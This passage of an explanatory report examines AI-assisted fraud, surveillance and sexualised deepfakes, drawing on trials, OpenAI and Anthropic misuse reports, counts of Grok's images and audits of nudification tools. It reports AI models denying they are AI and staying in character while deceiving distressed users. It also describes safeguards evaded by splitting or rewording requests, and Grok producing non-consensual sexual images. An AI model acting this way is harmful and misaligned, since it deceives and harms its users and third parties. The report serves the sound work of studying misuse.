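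More importantly, nobody in the trial received a phishing email written by a person, so the trial can't show whether AI made the emails more effective. An earlier trial included that comparison. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports that 54% of recipients clicked on links in emails by human experts, 54% in fully automated emails and 56% in emails that AI wrote with human help, compared with 12% in the control group. Spear phishing messages are tailored to their recipients, which is probably why the rates for AI and expert emails are so much higher than those among the older volunteers.

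AI therefore only matched the experts, but it was far cheaper. Brookman cites research in which AI cut the cost of a personalised phishing message from $4.60 to 12 cents. If both kinds of message work equally well and cost is what limits the swindler, AI gets him about 38 times as many clicks for the same money. Neither trial tested whether cost is the limit.

### A week of messages from a stranger

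In romance-baiting fraud, a stranger befriends or courts the victim online over weeks or months, then recommends a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with human operators at the befriending stage. Volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, believing both were human. One partner was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the other was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The conversations were platonic, and volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each partner. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

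Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% (about ten people) did what the AI partner asked and 18% (about four) did what the human asked. They also gave the AI partner higher trust scores, and a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such trials if people trusted both partners equally. Volunteers sent the AI partner 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it a very good listener.

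Small differences in the set-up could explain some of this. The AI partner recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so a few people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners took part as one of their work duties and lacked a professional scammer's experience. The results also exclude another ten volunteers who dropped out before the end. Installing a free app for a new friend takes far less trust than sending him one's savings. The trial shows that AI could win trust from people who had agreed to talk to it, and perhaps more trust than a novice could.

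The safeguards did little to stop romance-baiting scams. When Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the same kind of human persona, each denied being an AI in all 100 attempts to make it admit that it was one. They also ran three content filters, programs that flag harmful text, on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations. Meta's Llama Guard 3, which had caught 98% of tax scams and 76% of online shopping scams, flagged only 2% of these conversations, and did so because of innocuous messages. OpenAI's filter flagged 19%, also for the wrong reasons, and Google's flagged under 2%. The OpenAI and Google filters mainly detect abusive language, so it isn't surprising that they missed scams written in kind language.

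These results support the difficulty claim better than the voice apps do. Most of the conversation would be harmless if the person behind it were honest, and scammers usually hand the victim to a senior colleague before asking for money, so the crime may never appear in the assistant's conversation. Developers cultivate friendliness and attention for the sake of ordinary users, but these qualities also won the volunteers' trust, so making an assistant a better companion would presumably make it a better scammer. One part of the problem looks easier, because a developer could train its models never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, though this would make them somewhat less useful for role-play. Later models may already do better, since both models in the trial are now well out of date.

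Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them victims of trafficking. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish their writing and draft replies. The researchers found interviewees through charities and personal contacts, so the sample may not be typical, but the accounts are evidence that real scam operations use a mainstream assistant. None of the interviewees described an operation that had automated the whole process of winning a victim's trust. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI.

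## What developers report about scam operations

Unlike victims and the police, a developer that runs its own assistant can see what scammers ask for, because their requests pass through its computers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic publish accounts of scammers they have caught and banned. These accounts and the testimony of scam workers are the best evidence that criminals use mainstream assistants as well as software without safeguards.

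### How a developer catches a scammer

Detection starts with classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for signs of harm. Investigators then look for what the classifiers missed, a role that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) calls a "safety net". They can't read millions of conversations, so they use software that summarises conversations in bulk and then summarises the summaries. This can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single exchange.

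Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes four accounts that North Korean hackers opened in October 2024. Automated checks banned two of them immediately, and the hackers abandoned the other two without typing anything. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) recounts how a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing Kenyan political posts.

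A single request seldom shows that a user is running a scam. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of dual-use requests, such as translating a text or creating a website. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in an account's activity over time, but by the time a pattern emerges, the model has already given a good deal of help.

The developer then bans the accounts and often passes details to other companies and the authorities, but scammers tend to come back. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a group, probably in Cambodia, that ran fake investment chats on WhatsApp. When WhatsApp closed the chats, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them.

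### Date Bait

OpenAI's investigators divide a scam into the "ping" (first contact), the "zing" (stirring up emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money). *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) applies this division to Date Bait, their name for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men and very likely run from Cambodia.

For the ping, the scammers had ChatGPT write advertisements for a high-end dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. They paid to show these on social media to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads linked to an AI chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram.

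There, human operators using ChatGPT and automated messages kept posing as the receptionist, in increasingly romantic and explicit language. They invited the man to join a dating platform, where AI-written announcements congratulated fictitious clients on completing "missions" and winning prizes. Once he trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to complete more and more expensive missions of his own, such as buying a VIP card, supporting a "chosen girl" in a competition or putting down a hotel deposit.

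The scammers called the final payment the "kill", and they invented fees to justify it. One letter told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct a data processing error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but it was worth about $1,200 at the time. When a victim had sent all he could, the scammers blocked him and marked the case as closed.

### Lawyers for people already defrauded

Another operation, False Witness, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers, again very likely in Cambodia, posed as lawyers who could get the money back.

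The scammers used ChatGPT to write promotional material for at least six fake law firms. To win victims' trust, they wrote in the style of experienced attorneys, claimed that the International Criminal Court was supervising the work, and promised to charge nothing until victims had recovered everything. They then required a 15% "service fee" before the supposed release of the funds, a deposit to activate an account, or a consultation fee. They also had ChatGPT produce fake bar association membership cards, and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking outside help.

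One website linked to the scam imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Anyone who clicked "file a complaint" there reached the scammers on Telegram, so some of these victims may be missing from the FBI's figures.

The FBI and at least one of the law firms that the scammers impersonated have issued public warnings about this scam, so OpenAI is not the only source of evidence for it. For Date Bait, OpenAI relies mainly on what the scammers typed.

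### Mostly office work

Many of these groups' requests would look normal in any company. Date Bait's staff asked ChatGPT for help updating a website, analysing accounts and tracking the performance of a "Lead Generation" department. They also had it translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. Translation was also the most common request in False Witness. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to organise schedules and assign desks and dormitory places.

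An assistant that refused all such requests would not be useful to honest businesses. This supports the claim that user-directed harm is hard to prevent, but only for some of the help the scammers got. ChatGPT also wrote daily reports that listed each target with a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to extract at the end. It generated a New York State Bar Association membership card, which has few honest uses other than as a film prop. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. These requests were suspicious even without any knowledge of the wider operation. OpenAI mentions no refusals in either case.

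### When the scammer is a victim too

OpenAI found another network through a lead from WhatsApp, very likely in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city known for scam compounds. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the network's members ran several frauds at once. They used dating personas to introduce fake investments in cryptocurrency and gold, offered bogus gambling bonuses, and impersonated police officers to collect fines for serious crimes. They also generated images of forged passports and legal notices.

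Other requests concerned the workers. Users had ChatGPT create advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, with flights, meals and visas included. They also used it to keep records of employees' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. Some conversations referred to apparent detention, escape attempts, and whether people trafficked and forced to scam could be prosecuted. These are common signs of debt bondage, although OpenAI could not determine any particular person's circumstances.

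This complicates the idea of a user who wants the harm, because the person typing a love letter to a stranger may be acting under threat, on behalf of a boss. The stranger's loss is the same, but the blame shifts to the boss. The compound's managers were also harming the workers, who are third parties too, since a debt ledger and a misleading job advertisement are tools for trapping them. Banning the accounts may protect the strangers for a while, but it does little for the workers unless the authorities act on what OpenAI passes to them.

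### Dating apps full of AI personas

The scammers in these cases still wrote or sent many of the messages themselves. A Chinese app studio that Anthropic caught in 2026 handed most of the conversation to Claude. The studio ran more than 20 dating apps for Americans and advertised them as fully human. Anthropic found that more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April. The personas' traffic totaled about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per person.

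About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Customers had a message quota and bought coins to refill it. The studio hired real people for what Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls, and paid them per call or message. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for these workers to tap. The studio's software generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked which customers had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

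Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing inside a conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money. That explains most of the failure. But in a few sampled cases, including conversations where people disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude did identify the harm in its reasoning and stayed in character anyway, so better understanding would not have helped.

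The people on the apps were typing to Claude, which makes them users under Anthropic's definitions, and the studio was the operator. Strictly speaking, this was a conflict between two principals, and a rule against operators using a model against its users would cover it. The same is true of the men who chatted with Date Bait's automated receptionist, but not of the victims of False Witness, who as far as anyone knows heard only from a person. As scammers automate more of their conversations, more of their victims will become users, whom developers already have rules to protect.

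Anthropic calls the dating apps a "cousin" of a case from its August 2025 report. In that case, a lead from an independent researcher had led Anthropic to a Telegram bot that sold help with romance scams and had over 10,000 users a month. The bot offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. A scammer could, for instance, ask the bot how to compliment a target, then send the reply himself.

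Anthropic describes the dating apps as operating on a much larger scale, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. The bot had 10,000 customers, presumably many of them scammers, while the dating apps had 25,000 targets. If each of the bot's customers was working on just three people, the bot reached more people than the apps did. A clearer change is that in 2026 nobody had to copy the messages across.

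### Surveillance

People under surveillance often never find out, and those who do may have to complain to the same authority that is watching them. Developers' records therefore matter even more for surveillance than for fraud.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant in Mali used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system can produce a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain records, but Claude removed that requirement from the component that writes the dossiers when the consultant asked. Banning him stopped his design work but not the system, which runs on local models.

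Two Iranian units linked to the security forces used 16 accounts between them. One claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The other built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that harvested people's identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but complied with many requests for profiling software.

A Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they came in, and role-played an expert checking the deception. It declined to help with covert interrogation or to create fake personas on a large scale.

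In another case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest. The user tried again with a different prompt and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean close monitoring or a coercive summons. Over many sessions, a state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents without intervention. Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in these cases.

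OpenAI's earlier cases were more modest. One user asked ChatGPT to write a proposal for a tool that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of journeys by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, but did not ask it to build the tool. Another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave only public information, which did not include the organisers' names.

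Anthropic was trying to prevent this kind of use, so its failures are better evidence that prevention is difficult than those of a voice-cloning company that relied on a tick-box. An Iranian hacker who openly asked for malicious software was refused nine times out of ten, but did better when he hid his purpose by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. This is a clear example of the dual-use problem. By contrast, the purpose of the guidance on ten named citizens was evident in the text, and a more consistent model would have refused the second time as well.

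### Three checks for every scam

People also use ChatGPT to identify scams. In an October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that they did so millions of times a month, and "up to three times more often" than scammers used it for scams. For every scam operation in the report, OpenAI also saw ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for someone who asked about it.

OpenAI did not explain how it estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it, and "up to" means the ratio could be lower. Even at face value, the estimate implies a lot of fraudulent use. If people checked suspicious messages two million times a month, scammers used ChatGPT at least about 670,000 times, though a few thousand scammers using it often could account for that.

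The checks are also much easier to count. Someone who asks whether a text message is a scam makes their purpose clear, but a scammer can ask for a translation without mentioning the scam. OpenAI has probably missed a larger share of the scams than of the checks, which would make the true ratio of checks to scams lower.

Uses differ in how much harm or good they do. One advertisement for Klub Romantis could reach thousands of men, while a check protects only the person who asked, who was already suspicious, and perhaps a relative. The ratio would be a reasonable place to start in judging whether ChatGPT makes fraud better or worse overall. It is less relevant to people who lost money to strangers' use of it, since protecting other people doesn't compensate them.

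### How far to trust the reports

Both companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's investigators described their March 2025 cases as "representative of broader patterns", but in September 2026 they said that their latest ones "aren't typical misuse" and that they had picked the most notable and novel. The later description is safer to rely on, so the published cases don't show that most scammers who use Claude build dating apps.

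The companies can also publish only the misuse they catch, which skews the picture in the other direction. A scammer who tells ChatGPT what he does is easier to find than one who only asks for translations. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent elaborate or blatant misuse relative to routine requests such as translation, which a model has the least reason to refuse.

The companies' reports lack the totals needed to calculate rates. OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks of all types by October 2025, after about 20 months of publishing, but gave no estimate of how many it had missed. Neither company says how many honest customers it banned by mistake. Each company also sees only its own part of a scam. OpenAI acknowledged in the June 2025 edition of its report that it is only one part of a larger system, and the dating-app studio used models from several companies, each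 for a different job.

Estimates of losses are even weaker, because they rely on the scammers' own words, and a supervisor reporting to his boss has reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI warns that it couldn't verify the claims in the Date Bait case, which suggested that the scammers were taking thousands of dollars a day. It introduces the operation as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but in the section on impact it mentions only hundreds of targets, many of whom may have paid nothing. OpenAI gives no total for the Poipet network. In 2025, Anthropic described a recruitment fraud in which scammers had Claude rewrite clumsy English to read like a native speaker's, but it could not confirm any victims.

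These companies are reporting on themselves, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations. An account that ends with a ban makes the company look vigilant. Admissions against a company's interests deserve more weight, such as Anthropic's account of Claude recognising harm and continuing. The dating-app figures are also more reliable than most, because Claude held the conversations and Anthropic could count them without relying on the studio's claims.

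### Old frauds at a lower price

OpenAI's investigators concluded in October 2025 that most of the scammers they disrupted were fitting AI into existing schemes rather than inventing new ones. They thought targeted advertising did much to draw people into the Date Bait scam. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, similarly told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but doesn't change who governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

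For fraud this is probably right. It is a convenient conclusion for OpenAI, since it makes ChatGPT look less responsible, but Anthropic also found no new techniques in the dating apps, and the scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed described the same routine uses. Nothing in False Witness would have puzzled a swindler fifty years ago. (Hacking may be different, given that in 2025 one criminal used Claude to steal data from and extort perhaps 17 organisations in a month.)

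But a cheaper fraud can have more victims, and some of the savings are large. Date Bait's supervisors did not share a language with their workers. Without machine translation, they would have needed to hire bilingual staff or target people closer to home. Ordinary translation software could have done part of this work, so ChatGPT contributed less than machine translation in general did. However, such software doesn't also rewrite a message in the style of an American lawyer.

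The dating apps' personas sent 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. A person who sends one message a minute for eight hours sends 480, so the studio would have needed roughly 350 people typing every day. Large scam compounds have workforces of that size, so the scheme was possible without AI, but with Claude an app studio could run it without hiring that many people.

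## Counting the sexualised images Grok made of real people

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on scammers, because the conversations are private. But some conversations with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, are public. People on the social network X can tag @Grok in a reply, and it posts its answer, including any images, in the same thread. In late December 2025, users began flooding it with requests for nudification, which means altering a photo of a real person to show them naked or sexualised without their consent. Journalists and researchers could collect and count the resulting images.

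xAI developed Grok and runs the account, and X has the same parent company. A woman whose photo somebody else alters is a third party even if she uses X herself, because she didn't ask for the picture.

### One reply instead of four steps

@Grok could edit photos from about April 2025, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an investigation under Canadian privacy law. In July xAI gave it a new model that kept faces closer to the original. On 23 and 24 December X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including those of other users. The button opened Grok's website, where people could make a new version and then post it on X themselves. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply.

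To make and share a fake nude, an abuser used to have to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the image in private and publish it somewhere else, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. On X, the photo and the audience were already there, so an abuser could do this with one reply.

Many users made no effort to disguise their requests. X and xAI told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round their safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss", and some probably did. But *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found that "put", "remove" and "bikini" were among the most common words in image requests. For its analysis *Grok’d*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group, gathered 1,625 abusive requests from one hour on 7 January. More than half used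 similar or repeated wording. CIR had searched by keyword, which favours repetitive requests, but the sample still shows that a simple filter would have caught many of them.

### Three million or 1.8 million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January. It judged 12,995 of them sexualised, and 101 of those seemed to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center then scaled up to all the images from those eleven days, about 4.62 million:

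12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

With a random sample this large, chance would shift the first total by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is based on far fewer images, so it could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000.

Misclassification is a bigger worry. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini sorted the images, and its F1 score was 95%, according to Red Hot Cyber. An F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged images that really belong in the category) and recall (the share of images in the category that the model flags):

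F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A score of 95% could reflect false alarms, misses or both. If it applies to the sexualised label, the true total was about 2.7 million if every error was a false alarm and about 3.3 million if every error was a miss. People at the Center checked all the images of children by hand, so false alarms are less of a concern there.

The New York Times made its own estimate. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model looked for women and the other for sexual content, and the reporters checked a selection themselves. They put the share of sexualised images of women at 41% or more and applied it to the nine days from 31 December to 8 January:

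0.41 × 4.4 million ≈ 1.8 million

Most of the gap between the two totals arises because the Center also counted men and children and covered two extra days. In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81% of the people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. If the same was true of the Center's three million images, about 2.4 million showed women. The extra days account for perhaps another 100,000. The remaining half a million or so probably comes from stricter criteria at the Times, which called its estimate conservative.

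Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day. According to TechSpot, she estimated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. Together these figures imply a total of about 190,000 images a day, sexualised or not. That is well under half the average that Conger and colleagues found, so she may have captured only some of the posts.

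| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Oh | One day in early January | Suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |

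### What the images leave out

The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted anyone in swimwear as sexualised. It did not look at the original photos or the requests, or try to establish consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its count of three million could therefore include images of a woman who was already wearing a bikini in the original photo, a man who asked for a joke picture of himself, and a realistic person who doesn't exist. Conger and colleagues also classified finished images, so their count of 1.8 million has much the same weakness.

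Bouchaud's data give some idea of how common consent was. About 95% of the posts that mentioned @Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. This suggests that most people were asking about somebody else's picture. But the figures cover every kind of request to Grok, and perhaps only a quarter of those requests were for images.

These figures count images rather than victims, and one woman may appear in dozens. But they include only images the @Grok account posted, not those people made with the "Edit Image" button or in the separate Grok app, where the pictures were often more explicit. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, examined 2,000 conversations from the app and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity.

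Even after these deductions, the number of victims must be large. If only one in ten of the Times's 1.8 million images showed a real woman who hadn't agreed to it, Grok made 180,000 such images in nine days. The FBI logged 22,364 AI-related complaints in a year. The two figures measure different things, and a bikini picture usually does less harm than losing one's savings. But Grok is known to have made these images, whereas the fraud records almost never identify the assistant involved.

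### What victims report

Much less is known about the people in the pictures, whose experiences Fontana and colleagues leave to future research. The best evidence they cite comes from 75 interviews on image-based sexual abuse in general, which McGlynn and colleagues published in 2021. Beyond immediate distress, the harms included isolation, a rupture in people's social lives and a feeling that their existence was under threat. Interviews like these can show what kinds of harm occur but not how often. They also predate Grok, and image-based sexual abuse includes the sharing of real nude photos, so they can't establish whether a fake picture does as much damage as a real one.

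Fontana and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey by Brigham and colleagues, who asked Americans what they thought of AI-generated intimate images made without consent. Respondents strongly opposed making and sharing such images, especially ones that showed sexual acts. These findings are about public attitudes, not the effects on victims.

On X, the altered picture usually appeared under the woman's own post, where she and her followers could see it. One woman replied to hers, "Immediately delete this." Victims who reported the pictures to X may have fared no better. Fontana and colleagues describe a test from 2024, before Grok could edit photos, in which researchers reported images on X as non-consensual nudity. X removed none of them in three weeks, but it quickly took down images the researchers reported for breach of copyright.

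Complaints are also a poor guide to how often this happens. X told the Commissioner that by 6 March 2026 it had removed 126 posts in response to reports from Canadian users. That is far below the estimates from sampling, even allowing for Canada's small share of X's market.

### Fourteen times as many images

The sudden rise and fall in Grok's output is a rough natural experiment. In the nine days before Musk's post, the account posted 311,762 images. In the next nine it posted over 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many. The "Edit Image" button had been live for most of the earlier period, and Grok had been able to edit photos for months. On 31 December, many more people seem to have learned about the feature and found it funny, and every public reply showed it to more people. Musk's post doesn't explain the whole increase, because AI Forensics reports that such requests were already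 growing through December.

The fall is harder to interpret because the companies made two changes at once. They say that on 8 January they limited image-making through @Grok to paying subscribers and blocked the account from answering requests for sexualised images of identifiable people. Six days later they extended the block to Grok's other versions.

AI Forensics' figures help to separate the effects of the paywall and the block. Users with verified accounts (roughly the paying ones) made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on as before, the paywall would have cut the number of images by 78% but left the sexualised share about the same. Yet the share showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Unless subscribers had been much less likely than other users to make such images, the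 block caused most of that fall.

X told the Commissioner that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by approximately half. If the volume and the share both fell as AI Forensics' figures suggest, the number of sexualised images dropped by much more, over 95%. X may have counted only images that broke its rules, which would exclude many of the bikini images. The Commissioner couldn't tell what total X had halved, and xAI supplied no figures for the separate app.

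The dates of the images are more damaging to X and xAI than the percentages. The companies say they learned of the problem and began work on it on 28 December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample runs from the next day to the day of the first restrictions, so its estimated three million images all date from after the companies knew of the problem.

### Whether the limits held

The limits mostly worked at first on X itself. Conger and colleagues found in late January that Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still dressed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

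Nine Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photos of themselves and each other, with invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In mid-January, the chatbot produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. Two weeks later, it produced them for 29 of 43 requests, a drop in the rate that could be due to chance.

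Fontana and colleagues ran the most careful test of the public account. They collected two million Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and examined the 50,041 that had a Grok-made image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a person checked each one. In 1,526 cases, about 3% of the 50,041, the user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had supplied it. In 57 of those cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Another 1,436 conversations had images that were no longer available, perhaps partly because X had deleted them. Even if all of those had been abusive, the rate would still have been below 6%.

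The 65% and 3% figures aren't comparable, so they don't show a fall. Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request, so many of the swimsuit images in the January counts wouldn't have qualified, and their data doesn't cover the time before the limits. Their result does show that the abuse continued through the whole period, despite rules meant to stop it.

Nine users made a fifth of the remaining requests, and 170 repeat requesters made more than half. By then, all of them should have been paying subscribers. CIR had pointed out in January that the paywall, despite the anger it caused, made abusers easier to trace and keep out. X says it suspended repeat offenders, but it evidently missed some.

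In June 2026 WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes still on Grok's website, including images of celebrities and an American congresswoman, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) adds that users had learned to describe the scene they wanted in veiled terms. By October Grok would refuse the most blunt request. When a Guardian reporter asked it to remove a woman's dress, it declined but offered a "less explicit version" in which the dress might become underwear (SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt*, 2026). The woman in that test was AI-generated, and Grok might have treated a photo of a real person differently.

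### How hard it was to prevent

CIR argues that basic safeguards work, because ChatGPT and Google's image tool Nano Banana screen requests and have seen far less visible abuse. But ChatGPT gives its pictures to one user in private, so someone sampling posts on X would never come across them. The Reuters test is better evidence. The reporters tried the same or nearly the same requests on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. The test was small, and the reporters didn't try very hard to get round refusals, though neither did most of the users who flooded X in January.

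Blunt requests were therefore not hard to block. Three competitors had largely solved the problem, and xAI greatly reduced it within days of acting. The Commissioner concluded that X and xAI could have built in robust safeguards before launch at a comparable cost. That was a regulator's judgment rather than the result of a trial, but the competitors' record supports it. Unlike the voice app in the grandmother's case, Grok also had enough information about the user's purpose, because the reporters told it outright that the subject had not agreed.

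Money and attention may explain the delay better than technical difficulty. During the surge, X's head of product announced the company's highest engagement ever, though he didn't mention the images. Oregon and Virginia allege in lawsuits filed in November 2026 that xAI deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users (Dupré, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, 2026), but no court has ruled on the claim.

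The abuse that continued after the limits is harder to stop. Users in Fontana and colleagues' data asked Grok to open two shirt buttons, make a dress transparent, change a pose or copy a costume from a second photo, often in combination. They seldom asked for a bikini. A costume designer might make some of these requests for good reasons, and the harm may be apparent only from both photos and the result together. Even three of the researchers, labelling the same 200 conversations, sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate or showed a real person.

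Consent is even harder to establish, because Grok had no way to check whether the 57 users who said they were the person in the picture were telling the truth. The Commissioner accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a service like X. A provider can avoid the question by refusing to sexualise any real person, but it would then also refuse adults who want such pictures of themselves. The provider would still have to decide what counts as exposure. In the Guardian's test, ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress, but both removed a hijab when asked, an edit Grok described as a fairly simple "clothing/hair change".

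## Audits of open-weight models and tools without safeguards

xAI could restrict Grok because every request passed through the company's own computers. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control once people have downloaded it. The developer then has no accounts to ban and no conversations to check, and it can't fix copies that people already have.

Before publishing an open-weight model, the developer can train it to refuse some requests or leave sexual images out of its training data. But anyone with a copy can train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. People often do this for ordinary reasons, such as teaching an image model a style of drawing, but they can also use it to put back what the developer left out. The developers of Wan, an open-weight video model, reported filtering inappropriate material from its training data, yet Cui, Wu and Zhang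 (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found that Wan was the main source of sexual deepfake videos on the message board they studied. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) accepts that no safeguard on an open-weight model is perfect, but argues that developers who choose their training data carefully still make abusive videos harder to produce.

Many abusers use a nudification website instead of running a model themselves. These sites typically run on open-weight models but otherwise work like any online service. The operator receives the photo and the payment, so it could refuse the request or close the account, but it has little reason to because its business is selling fake nudes.

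### Models that copy one person

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined Civitai and Hugging Face, two websites where people share AI models. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Most were small add-on files that teach a general image model one person's likeness, sometimes from only 20 photos. Some depicted people who were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers labelled 2,083 models of real people from the two sites by hand, and 96% depicted women.

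These download counts can't show how many fake nudes people made. Someone might use one downloaded model to make thousands of pictures or none, and some users may only have wanted a portrait of a film star. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can count what people make on their own computers. Only 14.5% of the Civitai models had the tag "sexy", and well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). The tags probably understate the sexual uses, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. In practice, Civitai applied this rule to the sample pictures advertising a model, not to what the model could make.

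Civitai enforced its rule against photorealistic depictions of children much better, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them. In 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites investigations that found about 5,000 of these models then moved to Hugging Face. Its own survey, done before the ban, counted 33,804 on Civitai, so about 15% would have moved. The rest may still be available, because Cui and colleagues found an archive that keeps copies of models other sites have deleted. Nearly all the explicit models that users of the message board shared came from this archive, and the original host had removed 63% of the archive's models at least once.

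### Prices and payments on nudification websites

In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2024), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues audited 20 popular nudification websites. According to Cui and colleagues' summary of the audit, users needed only a photo and a click, and the cheapest images cost 6 cents.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue published a larger audit in 2026, with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* identified 181 websites that together had 40.1 million visitors a month, including 9 million to the busiest site. In 2023 the research firm Graphika had counted 24 million monthly visitors to 34 providers, so traffic seems to have grown, though by much less than the number of sites. Some of the growth may come from a broader search, since the 2026 audit included face-swapping and photo-editing sites,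 where many visitors aren't trying to undress anybody. Its total also counts a person once for each site they visit.

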